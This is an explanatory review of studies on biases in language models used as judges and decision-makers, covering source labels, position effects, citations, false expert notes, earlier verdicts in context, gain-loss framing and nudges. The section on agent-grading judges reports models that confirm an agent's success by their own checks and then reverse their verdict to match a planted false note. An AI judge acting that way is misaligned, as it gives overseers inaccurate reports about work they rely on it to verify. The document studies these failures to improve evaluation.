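A better explanation may be that judges give a label more weight when it seems relevant. A recent date is some reason to trust an account of how a disease spreads, because medical knowledge has improved since 1950, but it is hardly a reason to prefer a story. Similarly, when the other answer came from an unknown source, an expert label shifted GPT-4o by 18 points on explanations, while a plain human label shifted it by 7. The judges may still have given the labels the wrong weight. A judge that can read both explanations should need the date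 only where it can't tell whether the content is still correct.

It is also unclear whether the stories were harder to choose between. A subjective comparison can be easy if one story is much better, and two competent explanations can be nearly tied. Neither study reports how divided the judges were without labels, or compares their verdicts with those of human raters who disagree. Comparing ELI5 with LitBench is therefore a weak test of whether ambiguity increases susceptibility.

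### Reasons that leave out the label

The judges also had to give a brief reason for each verdict. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of these reasons that mention the label. In the 2025 experiment, it was zero for both judges and every label. In the 2026 study, the rate for the date label on ELI5 was 46% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen and zero for the other four judges. On LitBench, it was at most 5% for every judge.

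A low mention rate is hard to interpret on its own because it covers all verdicts, including those the label didn't change. If a date decides 16 verdicts in 100, a judge that reports its reasons accurately might mention the date only about 16 times. But a rate of zero is too low for a judge whose verdicts shift by 16 points, so people who audit judges by reading their reasons would miss most of the effect. A mention doesn't prove that the label influenced the verdict, either. Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on ELI5, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its verdicts by only 3 points.

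### A recent date and a late position

Researchers use the term "recency bias" both for a preference for texts with a recent date and for a preference for texts that come late in a prompt. A judge could have either preference without the other.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, tested whether the order of two summaries affects which one a model prefers. Four models summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, and four judges (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1) compared the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won about 74% of comparisons in a first round, so the researchers made every summary about a tenth as long as its article, which cut that figure to 57%. Each judge then saw 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to pick a winner each time.

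Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. A judge choosing at random would reverse its verdict on 50% of pairs, but those reversals would favour the first and second positions about equally. With the article at the top of the prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first both times on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on only 1%. With the article after the summaries, those figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Moving the article can therefore turn a preference for the later text in the prompt into a preference for the earlier one, even though the information about the texts' ages stays the same.

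### Are close calls the cause?

Pairs of summaries with reversed verdicts were only slightly more similar in meaning than pairs with stable verdicts, averaging 0.876 and 0.868 on a measure where 1 means identical. A comparison of sentence structure gave almost the same result for the two groups. We might expect a larger difference if, as Zarei and colleagues suggest, judges fall back on position when they can't tell which summary is better.

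This does not rule out the explanation, because nearly all the summaries were close paraphrases, which left little variation to detect. Similarity is also a poor measure of how close two texts are in quality. Two summaries may be nearly identical except that one gets the key number wrong, and two very different summaries may be equally good.

A more direct approach is to let the judge call a tie. When judges could answer "Equal", the pairs they called equal in both orders were somewhat more similar than those where they named a winner both times (0.893 compared with 0.865). But adding the option made verdicts less consistent in six of the eight combinations. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs, but on another 26.4% it called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never answered "Equal", yet adding the option raised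 its reversals from 53.2% to 69.8%.

The researchers also had judges compare the summaries separately on informativeness, consistency, coherence and fluency. Adding both an "Equal" option and a written analysis before each verdict cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. But in both orders, judges called a tie in 51% to 67% of comparisons and named the same winner in only 9% to 29%. Disagreement remained far higher on informativeness (a median of 42.7%) than on fluency (4.0%). Judges often found the summaries equally fluent, whereas choosing the more informative one requires deciding which facts matter most, and competent readers may disagree about that.

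If two summaries are equally good, picking the first is no worse than choosing at random. A slight position bias could therefore decide many verdicts just by breaking ties. That would still distort a comparison in which one model's summaries always came first, but it is a much smaller fault than preferring a worse summary because of its position. The reversal rates can't distinguish tie-breaking from this larger fault, because nobody established which summaries were better.

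### Twelve tests of judges, repeated in 2026

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CALM, a set of tests for twelve biases in LLM judges. CALM compares a judge's verdicts before and after a change such as swapping the responses, adding an invented citation or claiming that 90% of people prefer one response. It also repeats the original prompt to measure how often verdicts change by chance.

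Ye and colleagues found more bias on a set of varied user requests than on questions with definite answers, and suggest this is because the responses to the user requests were closer in quality. But they tested order, majorities and citations only on the user requests, and padding, faulty reasoning and emotional tone only on the definite questions, so the difference may come from the cues rather than from ambiguity. GPT-4o changed its verdicts most often when the tone changed on the definite questions, keeping only 69.9% of them. It kept 77.6% on the user requests when the responses swapped places, even though its verdicts there were less stable to begin with.

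*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) repeated nine of CALM's tests and added three. In most of them, a wrong reaction is a changed verdict, but in the test of faulty reasoning it is a failure to change one. The study subtracted the changes that occurred when the same prompt was sent again. On average over the twelve tests, GPT-4o made 8.7 wrong reactions per 100 verdicts beyond chance, and the median for five judges released in 2026 was 9.7. The table gives the results for some of the cues.

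| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Five 2026 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Responses swapped | 21 | 1–6 |
| Majority claimed for the worse response | 3 | 1–6 |
| Invented citation on the worse response | 12 | 9–32 |
| Invented citation on the better response | 14 | 26–35 |
| Padding on the better response | 4 | 10–19 |
| Emotional tone on either response | 30 | 29–38 |

Although the averages are similar, sensitivity to individual cues changed a lot. The 2026 judges hardly reacted to order, but they reacted more strongly than GPT-4o to padding and citations in the better response, which two of the three added tests cover. On the nine CALM tests alone, the same results give a median of about 7.4 for the 2026 judges and 9.2 for GPT-4o, so whether newer judges look better or worse depends on the choice of tests.

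The 2026 judges tended to reject the response with a citation. This raised their median accuracy from 67% to 89% when the worse response had the citation and lowered it to 31% when the better one did. As with the fabricated citations in AuthorityBench, some suspicion was reasonable, but it was usually unreasonable to reject the better response because of its citation.

The low figures for order seem to conflict with the reversals Zarei and colleagues found, but their judges were older models and their summaries were near-paraphrases of equal length. Whether the 2026 judges would also be stable on such close pairs remains to be tested.

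Lukassen and colleagues also measured confidence directly, in eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. For most cues, these models changed 30% of the verdicts to which they had given a probability below 60%, and 3% of those above 90%. Emotional tone and citations on the better response were exceptions, and often overturned even confident verdicts. These measurements are much better evidence on close calls than the similarity of two summaries. The link between low confidence and changed verdicts probably holds for ordinary LLM judges too, since mostly the same prompts changed the verdicts of both kinds of judge.

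Uncertain verdicts changed more often, but as with switch rates, this does not show that the models gave cues more weight when unsure. On about a fifth of prompts with citations, claimed majorities, swapped responses or emotional tone, the typical model's probability moved by more than 10 points without changing the verdict.

### A false note about a checkable fact

Some judges can check the work they grade. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave judges the full record of an AI agent's work, along with tools to run code, inspect files and query databases. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge queried the database, found all 200 rows, checked their contents and concluded with 99% confidence that the agent had succeeded.

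The researchers then reran the judge with a false note stating that a domain expert had verified that the agent did not succeed. The judge made much the same checks and found the same 200 rows. It wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but added "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence" and answered no with 70% confidence.

If we treat the stated confidence as a probability, the note reduced the odds of success from 99:1 to 3:7, a factor of 231. An independent expert would have to be right about 99.6% of the time to justify a change that large. An expert might have known of a requirement that the judge had missed, but the note included none, and the judge had checked the requirements itself.

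Brown and colleagues tested four judges on five sets of tasks, adding a note that contradicted the judge's original verdict. The table compares database tasks, where a judge can often reach a verdict by running a query, with web research, where a judge must also decide whether sources support an answer. It shows each judge's accuracy without the note and the share of its correct verdicts that the note overturned.

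| Judge | Accuracy, database | Overturned, database | Accuracy, web research | Overturned, web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74% | 48% | 72% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% | 71% | 27% |
| Qwen3 235B | 57% | 77% | 69% | 14% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55% | 48% | 70% | 6% |

For three of the four judges, the note overturned a larger share of correct verdicts in the database tasks than in the others, which suggests that cues can matter even where the facts are easy to establish. But Qwen and GPT-OSS were much less accurate on the database tasks, so model uncertainty could explain part of their higher rates. Opus was about equally accurate on both, and the difference in its rates could be chance, since it gave only 61 correct verdicts in the database.

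The strength of the note also mattered. Averaged across all judges and tasks, a remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the work overturned 11% of correct verdicts, compared with 31% for the confident expert. It is reasonable that the expert's note had more effect, but both rates are too high.

Because the note contradicted every original verdict, it led Sonnet to correct 81 mistakes as well as overturn 78 correct verdicts. In a separate test on Sonnet, an instruction not to defer to earlier reviews cut the share of correct verdicts overturned from 18% to 5%, but also cut the share of mistakes corrected from 30% to 12%.

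The database case rules out the strongest form of the ambiguity hypothesis, that cues change answers only when the evidence leaves room for doubt. Cues may still change more answers when a judge is unsure. Brown and colleagues had each judge give three verdicts per task without the note, so a first test would be whether the note changed more verdicts on tasks where those three differed than on tasks where they agreed. Uncertainty about the evidence may not be the main cause, though. In 67% to 75% of the correct verdicts that the two Claude judges abandoned, they investigated much as before and reached the right conclusion, then reversed it to match the note.

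## Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

Someone using a language model to check thousands of forum posts can send each one in a separate conversation, but has to repeat the instructions each time. Checking many posts in one conversation is cheaper, but the earlier verdicts are then in the model's context when it judges the next post. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), short for "accumulated message effect on LLM judgments", tested whether those earlier verdicts change the next one.

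Temkit wrote 63 test items, 21 for each of three yes-or-no questions: whether a piece of code is ready for production, whether a forum comment is appropriate, and whether a meal is a healthy choice. Twelve models judged each item ten times in a new conversation and ten times after each of twelve histories. Each history contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier items, with verdicts that were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly divided. Usage limits cut short the tests of two Gemini models, leaving 84,088 responses.

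Temkit wrote the earlier verdicts into the conversation, so the models had not given them. The verdicts were accurate, but they all concerned other items, so they were no evidence about the new one and deserved little weight. At most, they could show a model where to set the threshold for a vague criterion such as "ready for production".

### Which way the verdicts moved

Temkit's bias score compares how often a model gives a target answer with and without the history:

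bias score = P(target | history) − P(target | new conversation)

The target is "yes" after a mostly-yes history and "no" after a mostly-no or balanced one. If a model answers "no" in 4 of 10 new conversations and in 6 of 10 after a mostly-no history, the score is +0.2. The effect size d is the average score divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small. Across all models and histories, the average score was −0.054 and d was −0.17.

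The average scores were about −0.11 after mostly-no histories, −0.10 after balanced ones and +0.05 after mostly-yes ones. Under the formula, a negative score after a mostly-no or balanced history means fewer "no" answers, so the share of "yes" answers rose by about 11, 10 and 5 percentage points, respectively. Temkit instead describes the negative scores as a shift toward "no", and reports that even balanced histories caused it.

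Temkit's examples support this reading. In new conversations, GPT-4.1 Nano called an angry customer's demand for a refund inappropriate all ten times. After ten earlier verdicts, most of them "no", it called the same demand appropriate all ten times. On code review, it also became more likely to start its answer with "Yes" after both mostly-no and mostly-yes histories.

The models therefore did not simply repeat their earlier answers. On the items that Temkit labelled ambiguous, a regression in the paper implies that "yes" answers rose by about 21 points after mostly-no histories, 16 after balanced ones and 4 after mostly-yes ones. Contrast could explain why the increases differed, since a rude comment looks milder after a series of threats, but it would not explain why "yes" became more common even after mostly-yes histories.

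### Five turns or fifty

The length of the history made almost no difference. Five earlier verdicts had the same average effect as fifty, and the correlation between length and bias score was below 0.01.

Temkit also placed five mostly-no turns in a conversation of 50 turns and filled the rest with balanced verdicts. When GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B judged code, their average score was −0.36 with the biased turns at the start, −0.39 with them at the end and −0.38 with them spread throughout. Temkit concludes that the position of the biased turns does not matter. But 50 balanced turns gave the same two models scores of −0.30 and −0.45 on the same code, an average of −0.375. The five biased turns may therefore have had no effect, in which case their position could not have mattered.

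The effect seems to depend on the earlier turns being judgments. When Temkit filled the history with 50 factual questions, such as the capital of France, and their answers, the scores shrank to −0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and −0.18 for Llama.

### Items that people and models find ambiguous

Temkit grouped the results both by a human label for each item and by the entropy of each model's ten answers in new conversations. The table compares the two groupings. Each observation is one model's bias score for one item after one history.

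| Temkit's label | Observations | Model always gave the same answer in new conversations | Model highly uncertain | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly good | 2,352 | 86% | 6% | −0.16 |
| Ambiguous | 2,316 | 79% | 12% | −0.28 |
| Clearly bad | 2,411 | 98% | 0.5% | +0.03 |

In 79% of the observations on "ambiguous" items, the model had given the same answer every time. Human-labelled ambiguity and model uncertainty are therefore different predictors, although they overlap. For example, Temkit considered the refund comment borderline, but GPT-4.1 Nano rejected it all ten times.

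The human labels are uncertain. Five outside raters sorted the items into the same three categories, and all five agreed on only 41% of them. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.69 on meals, 0.62 on comments and 0.28 on code. A majority of the raters put 10 of Temkit's 21 ambiguous items in the "clearly good" category.

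Other research also finds a partial overlap. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), the average agreement between 13 models and a human annotator was about 0.89 on texts where two other people agreed, and 0.66 where they disagreed. Models therefore disagreed with the annotator more often on texts that divided people, but each model could still be perfectly consistent. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) directly compared model uncertainty with human disagreement in content moderation and found that they did not fully match. Smaller models tended to be more confident than larger ones on every dataset.

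### Does ambiguity increase the effect?

When models had given the same answer every time in new conversations (zero entropy), the effect size d was −0.15. In the highest-entropy group, where answers were split roughly 7 to 3 or more evenly, it was −0.36. An earlier analysis without DeepSeek V4 Flash, the last model added, found almost the same effect sizes, with average scores of −0.041 and −0.127. The zero-entropy group still accounted for about three-quarters of the total shift because it was much larger.

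The same shift in log-odds in both groups could produce most of the difference between these averages, so they do not show that models gave the history more weight when they were uncertain.

Earlier verdicts cannot visibly push a model toward "yes" on an item it always approves, or toward "no" on one it always rejects. Approvals of the clearly bad items had plenty of room to rise but barely did, which is better evidence that the history has little effect when the answer is clear.

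Ten answers are also too few to measure uncertainty well. An item that a model approves 90% of the time has a 35% chance of showing zero entropy, and will then seem to shift by 10 points on average when the model judges it again, even if the history has no influence. If the model is evenly split on an item, two sets of ten answers differ by 18 points on average by chance. Temkit's correlation of 0.47 between entropy and the size of the shift in either direction must partly reflect this noise. All twelve histories were also compared with the same ten answers, so one unusual set distorts twelve scores.

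The study is smaller than its number of responses suggests. The 432 observations in the high-entropy group come from only about 36 combinations of a model and an item. Temkit estimates that the study's 8,387 bias scores carry about as much information as 870 independent ones.

Temkit could not read 7.09% of the responses as "yes" or "no". The overall d would have been −0.025 if all of these had gone the way that most reduced the effect, and −0.32 if all had gone the other way. Both extremes are unlikely, but the missing responses matter more for a claim about ambiguity than these bounds suggest, because excluding them may remove some of the clearest signs of uncertainty. Many came from Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3 30B, which gave answers such as "This depends on", a sensible reply to a borderline item.

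Code review had the largest effect of the three subjects (d = −0.25, compared with −0.13 for meals and −0.12 for comments) and the least agreement among raters. Temkit sees this as consistent with the idea that ambiguity increases the effect. The support is weak because there were only three subjects and the code prompts were also longer and more complex.

A larger experiment supports the link with model uncertainty. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small open models judge 2,000 online comments for harm and grade 2,000 short student answers, with 25 items in each prompt. Shuffling the items into new batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions, while making trivial changes to the prompt and keeping the batches the same changed at most 8.4%. They read each model's uncertainty from its probabilities instead of estimating it from repeated answers. Decisions changed for 14%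 to 38% of the items a model had been unsure about when it judged them alone, and for 6% to 21% of those it had been sure about.

These rates also don't measure how strongly the context influenced the verdicts, but a verdict could change even when the model was confident in it. Qwen3-4B gave one student's answer a 97% probability of being correct when grading it alone, but marked it only partly correct in two of three random batches.

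Xie and Alanwar also measured the influence of earlier verdicts separately from that of the other items. Temkit's histories always combined the two. They stopped a model just before it judged an item and replaced only its earlier verdicts with those from another batch. This changed 7% to 23% of decisions. Replacing only the texts of the other items changed 9% to 26%. The order of the other items mattered more than which items they were. This effect of order is compatible with Temkit's finding that position had no effect on the average shift, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

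### What a new conversation fixes

Both papers recommend judging an item in a new conversation when the decision matters, so that neither the earlier verdicts nor the other items can affect the result. If doing this for every item is too expensive, Temkit suggests prioritizing the uncertain ones, but Xie and Alanwar's results imply that many confident verdicts would still depend on the batch they were judged in.

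Giving each item a separate prompt can add little cost if the provider stores the instructions for reuse. Suppose the instructions take 2,000 tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) and each item takes 200. A separate prompt then uses 2,200 input tokens per item, compared with 280 in a batch of 25. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price to reuse stored instructions, the separate prompt costs as much as 400 tokens at the normal price, not counting the initial cost of storing the instructions.

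Judging each item in a separate conversation does not always produce a better verdict. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected the refund comment only in new conversations, and many people would prefer the verdict it gave after the history. Xie and Alanwar compared separate verdicts with the majority verdict from fifteen random batches. Where the two differed, the majority matched the human label more than half the time in four of the ten combinations of model and task. Separate judging also does not remove a model's own uncertainty or settle where to draw the line on a contested question.

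Starting a new conversation also does not help if the prompt itself contains an earlier verdict. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5, using a separate call for each score. Some prompts also described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and a randomly chosen earlier score below 4. These additions lowered the average score in seven of the models, by as much as 0.71 points in Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Part of the drop may come from describing the text as a revision.

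Code review was the least affected of their four kinds of task but the most affected of Temkit's three subjects, so a vague standard for good code probably does not fully explain Temkit's result.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier verdict. On one summary, the additions lowered the score by 0.46 points with this warning and 0.43 without it. When GPT-4.1 classified 219 business messages, a wrong earlier label cut its accuracy by 7.8 percentage points without the warning and had no net effect with it. The warning worked on only one of the two tasks, so it is safer to leave the earlier verdict out of the prompt when the judge does not need it.

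## Gain and loss wording, with and without more information

The wording of a question can sway a model even when the prompt contains no earlier verdicts. The best-known example of this effect in people is a problem from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1981 paper, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. A disease threatens to kill 600 people, and the reader chooses between two programmes. In one wording, the first programme saves 200 people for certain, and the second has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In the other, 400 people die for certain under the first programme, and the second has a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 do. The outcomes are the same, but people tend to choose the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

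Both programmes save 200 people on average, so neither is the correct choice. One person may want to guarantee some survivors, while another may want to give everyone a chance. The question is contested because competent people can disagree about it even when they have all the numbers.

But any reason for a choice applies equally to both wordings. A person who picks the certain option in one and the gamble in the other goes against their own preference at least once, unless they have no preference and let the wording decide. Researchers can therefore detect the inconsistency without a reference answer.

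### Reading more before choosing

If framing affects people or models because they lack information, it should affect them less when they can read more. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested this with four scenarios, which put 600 people, $600,000, 600 pieces of municipal equipment or 600 hectares of forest at risk. The safe option saves a third for certain, and the gamble saves everything or nothing. The gamble has a one-in-three chance of success for the people and the equipment, but the scenarios give only a range of 10% to 50% for the money and the forest.

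Each scenario had two versions, one worded in terms of gains and the other in terms of losses. Before choosing, a model could read up to 0, 2, 3 or 4 of seven cards, which covered cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects and who is affected. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, a model chose the safe option in the gain version than in the loss version. Nearly every figure is based on 120 choices per version.

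| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 (inconclusive) | 4 (within threshold) |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 (inconclusive) | 6 (inconclusive) |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 (within threshold) | 7 (inconclusive) | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 (inconclusive) | 7 (inconclusive) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

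Chandramouli and Gernand counted a model as swayed if its gap was at least 10 points and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. They counted it as within the threshold if the whole interval lay between −10 and +10 points, and as inconclusive otherwise. Without cards, the wording swayed all six models. With cards, 17 of the 18 gaps were smaller than the same model's gap without them, but the wording still swayed the model in 10 cases. Another 6 cases were inconclusive, and only 2 were within the threshold.

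Most of the added facts counted against the gamble. For instance, the cards list extra side effects and a longer duration for it, and only the benefits card gives it an advantage. The cards therefore give a model that chooses the gamble under loss wording mostly reasons to switch. Under gain wording, models already chose the safe option at least 83% of the time without cards, so the cards could not raise that share much. The gap between the two wordings could therefore shrink even if a model remained just as sensitive to wording.

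Gemini 2.5 Flash may be an example. Across all versions of the scenarios, including paraphrases, its gap fell from 30 points with no cards to 8 points with four. But loss wording changed the log-odds of a safe choice by about −2.1 in both conditions, which means it divided the odds by about eight.

The cards also changed the procedure. Models without cards answered immediately, while models with cards first chose which to read and answered in a later turn. The procedure was the same with two cards as with four. From two cards to four, the gap shrank by 6.7 to 12.5 points in four models but grew by 8.3 points in Qwen3 and 30 points in GPT-4o-mini. This is hard to explain if missing information was the main cause of the gap.

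In the money and forest scenarios, the most obviously missing fact was the gamble's exact chance of success, but the cards only restated the uncertainty. The people and equipment scenarios already stated that chance. The experiment therefore tests the effect of reading more, not of learning a particular missing fact. A more direct test would reveal the exact chance in some runs, show an equally long card with no new facts in others, and compare the gaps between gain and loss wording.

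For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak scenario that mentions 400 certain deaths. In that scenario, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 73% of runs with cards and GPT-4o in 66%, compared with at least 96.7% in every other scenario. The scenario closely resembles the 1981 problem, so the models may have repeated a pattern from their training text. They may also have reacted to the explicit mention of deaths.

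Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original four scenarios to 198 students. When students opened at most one card, they chose the safe option in 69% of decisions with gain wording and 49% with loss wording. When they opened more, their choices did not clearly differ between the two wordings. But the students decided how many cards to open, and they always saw the outbreak and money scenarios first, worded as gains, then the equipment and forest scenarios, worded as losses. Topic, fatigue or interest could therefore explain the results.

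### The same odds stated two ways

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested seven models on 240 decisions about healthcare, finance, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. One wording of each decision gave the chance of success, such as 60%, and the other gave the chance of not succeeding, 40%. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain.

The wording changed the answer in 32.4% of cases, but only 0.63% of cases were reversals between yes and no. In 98.1% of the changes, one of the two answers was "uncertain". Most often, a model was uncertain when it read the chance of success and advised against the action when it read the chance of failure. Random variation explains little of this, because in a follow-up with three of the models, answers differed in 34.3% of comparisons between wordings and 7.1% of comparisons between repeats of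 the same prompt.

"Uncertain" can be a sensible answer, since most of the scenarios don't say how much the person values the benefit or fears the downside. But both wordings leave out the same facts, so missing information can't by itself explain why the answer changes with the wording. Missing information might make a model easier to sway, but testing that would require versions of the scenarios that include the person's preferences.

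In the same follow-up, Zhang and colleagues largely removed the effect by stating the probabilities of both success and failure, which cut the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%. This added no information, because a model can easily calculate a 40% chance of failure from a 60% chance of success. Telling the models to work out both probabilities and base their advice on them cut the share only to 22.8%. These results suggest another reason why Chandramouli and Gernand's cards reduced the gap. Their benefits card describes what each option keeps and their worst-case card describes what it loses, so a model that opened both received both wordings.

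Loss wording raised the models' ratings of risk by 0.54 points on a five-point scale when the chance of success was 20%, but by 0.11 points when it was 80%. The outcome is equally uncertain at both levels, so the effect didn't depend only on uncertainty about the outcome, either.

### Checking that two prompts are equivalent

A difference in responses to two prompts measures framing only if the prompts state the same facts. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) had 82 models from 11 families choose between options A and B in an imaginary vote that could kill some of the voters. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with one prompt and 68.8% with the other. The two prompts are not logically equivalent as worded, although Wang and Zhang describe them that way.

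In the prompt that produced few votes for B, anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if less than 50% of people choose B. The prompt doesn't specify what happens to those who choose B otherwise. In the other prompt, those who choose B die if more than 50% choose A, and everyone survives if more than 50% choose B. This prompt doesn't specify whether those who choose A survive if most people choose A, or what happens in an exact tie.

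Wang and Zhang's equivalence check fills these gaps by assuming that people survive unless the prompt says they will die. Most readers would probably assume the same. But one prompt explicitly guarantees A's safety, while the other explicitly offers a way to save everyone, so a model that reads each prompt literally is given different facts.

Even if the prompts were perfectly equivalent, voters could have good reason to respond to them differently, because the safety of B depends on what other people choose. If everyone reads the same prompt, wording that attracts one voter to B will probably attract others, which makes B safer. The wording is then evidence about how others will vote. This doesn't apply to the disease problem, where the outcome doesn't depend on other readers. The difference of 64.5 percentage points therefore doesn't measure the effect of framing alone.

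### Models that reason before answering

Chandramouli and Gernand tested only models that answered directly. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models and reported that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were largely insensitive to gain-loss framing. Conversational models, which have less training in mathematical reasoning, were much more sensitive.

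However, their test changed the outcomes as well as the wording. In one example, a model chose between an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a certain win of 3,500. In the loss version, it chose between an 80% chance of losing 5,000 and a certain loss of 3,500. A person can consistently take the certain win in the first case and gamble to avoid the certain loss in the second.

Ge and colleagues measured consistency as

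1 − |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

averaged over the choices, where p is the share of runs in which a model picks a particular option. The score is 1 if a model always picks the gamble in one version and always rejects it in the other. A model that maximises its average winnings does this, because the gamble is worth 4,000 on average. It gambles to win and accepts the certain loss. But someone who takes the certain win and gambles on the loss, as people typically do, also scores 1. The measure therefore can't detect the classic human pattern.

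The study is better evidence that reasoning models calculate. The choices of the best-known commercial reasoning models correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an ideal player who maximises average winnings, compared with less than 0.5 for the conversational ones. In the disease problem, the same calculation gives both options equal value, so a model would need some other basis for its choice.

Calculation can't settle what to advise on personal decisions either. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' study, changed its advice in 32.6% of cases in Zhang and colleagues' main test, but in only 14.1% when they reworded a smaller set of scenarios as ordinary conversation. In Wang and Zhang's experiment, the difference between the two prompts was about 25 points with reasoning on and 76 with it off, although these groups may contain different models. Reasoning probably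 reduces sensitivity to wording, but it doesn't reliably remove it.

### Wording on questions with correct answers

Arithmetic problems can show whether framing also works when a question is uncontested and no facts are missing. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) gave six models 300 short problems comparing two people, for example by the time each spent on home maintenance. The correct answer was always "more", "less" or "equal". Some prompts included one of these words in a question or remark, and others were neutral.

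The researchers measured how often a model gave a particular answer when that answer was wrong. For example, "more" was wrong on 213 problems, so a model that answered "more" on 71 of them would have a 33% error rate for that answer. Including an answer word in the prompt tended to make models give that answer more often. Models rarely answered "equal" by mistake with neutral prompts, but prompts containing "equal" raised this error rate to as much as 94%.

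These problems have undisputed answers and include every fact a model needs, so framing effects don't require a disputed answer or missing information. Shafiei and colleagues also describe the bias as independent of model uncertainty, but this is doubtful. The models had to answer in one word without showing any working, which was hard for many of them. Even with a neutral prompt, 93% of Qwen2.5-3B's wrong answers were "more". GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 generally made fewer errors and were less affected by the wording, and letting models write out their reasoning reduced the effect. We would expect this pattern if wording mattered more when a model couldn't work out the answer.

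*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test, FramingQA, that extends the comparison to law, medicine and finance. In one legal example, a person wants to bring a small claims case against a national chain whose local branch has closed. An expert labelled the case "courts". Different versions of the question ask whether it is a courts question or a consumer question. Every version keeps the full description of the case, unlike tests that remove facts from clinical questions.

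Nine open models answered 55% to 62% of the multiple-choice questions correctly when the wording was neutral. When the question named an option without giving a reason for it, the effect varied greatly between models. Mistral 7B was correct 87.9% of the time if the question named the right option and 27.5% if it named a wrong one. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 67.3% and 61.0%. Difficulty alone doesn't explain why the difference was about 60 points in one model and 6 in the other, since all nine had similar accuracy on neutral questions. The two models may have differed in confidence, which Kim and colleagues did not measure.

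In the yes-or-no format, no model answered every version of the question correctly for any case. This is a strict test, because each case had about 63 versions. A model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would answer all 63 correctly for only about 4% of cases. The models' average accuracy in this format was only 52% to 61%, and guessing would give 50%, so many of the failures may have had little to do with framing.

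The correct answers are also less clear-cut than in arithmetic. A small claims case against a shop could reasonably count as both a courts question and a consumer question, and the medical cases deliberately include diagnoses with overlapping symptoms. FramingQA shows that framing can affect models' answers even when questions have an answer key, but it therefore doesn't show that ambiguity is irrelevant to framing effects.

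### Defaults and suggestions

The layout of a choice can also favour an option, for example by making it the default. Such changes, which leave every option available, are called nudges. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) compared eight models with people in a game where players choose between baskets of prizes and can spend points to reveal the hidden contents one at a time. The version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026), extended the comparison to 14 models.

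In games without a default, people chose the would-be default basket 51% of the time. When that basket was the default, people chose it 88% of the time, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini chose it every time. The stronger reasoning models in the 2026 version, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people.

A model can be more sensitive to a default than people are without making a mistake. The default here was the basket with the most prizes, ignoring their value, and accepting it immediately avoided the cost of looking. People's average earnings rose from 161 to 175 points when the game offered a default, and nearly all the models earned between 175 and 179. The models that always accepted the default did at least as well as people, but a badly chosen default could have lowered their earnings.

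Random suggestions test more clearly whether models give a nudge too much weight. The game recommended a basket at random and revealed one of its better prizes for free. People accepted 35% of suggestions that came before their first choice, and most of the older models accepted significantly more. In the 2025 version, GPT-4o earned 171 points without suggestions, the same as people. With early suggestions it earned no more than 159, while people's earnings hardly changed.

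At the lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time. More reasoning made it less likely to do so, but the next setting cost nearly 30 times as much, and the one after that more than 100 times as much.

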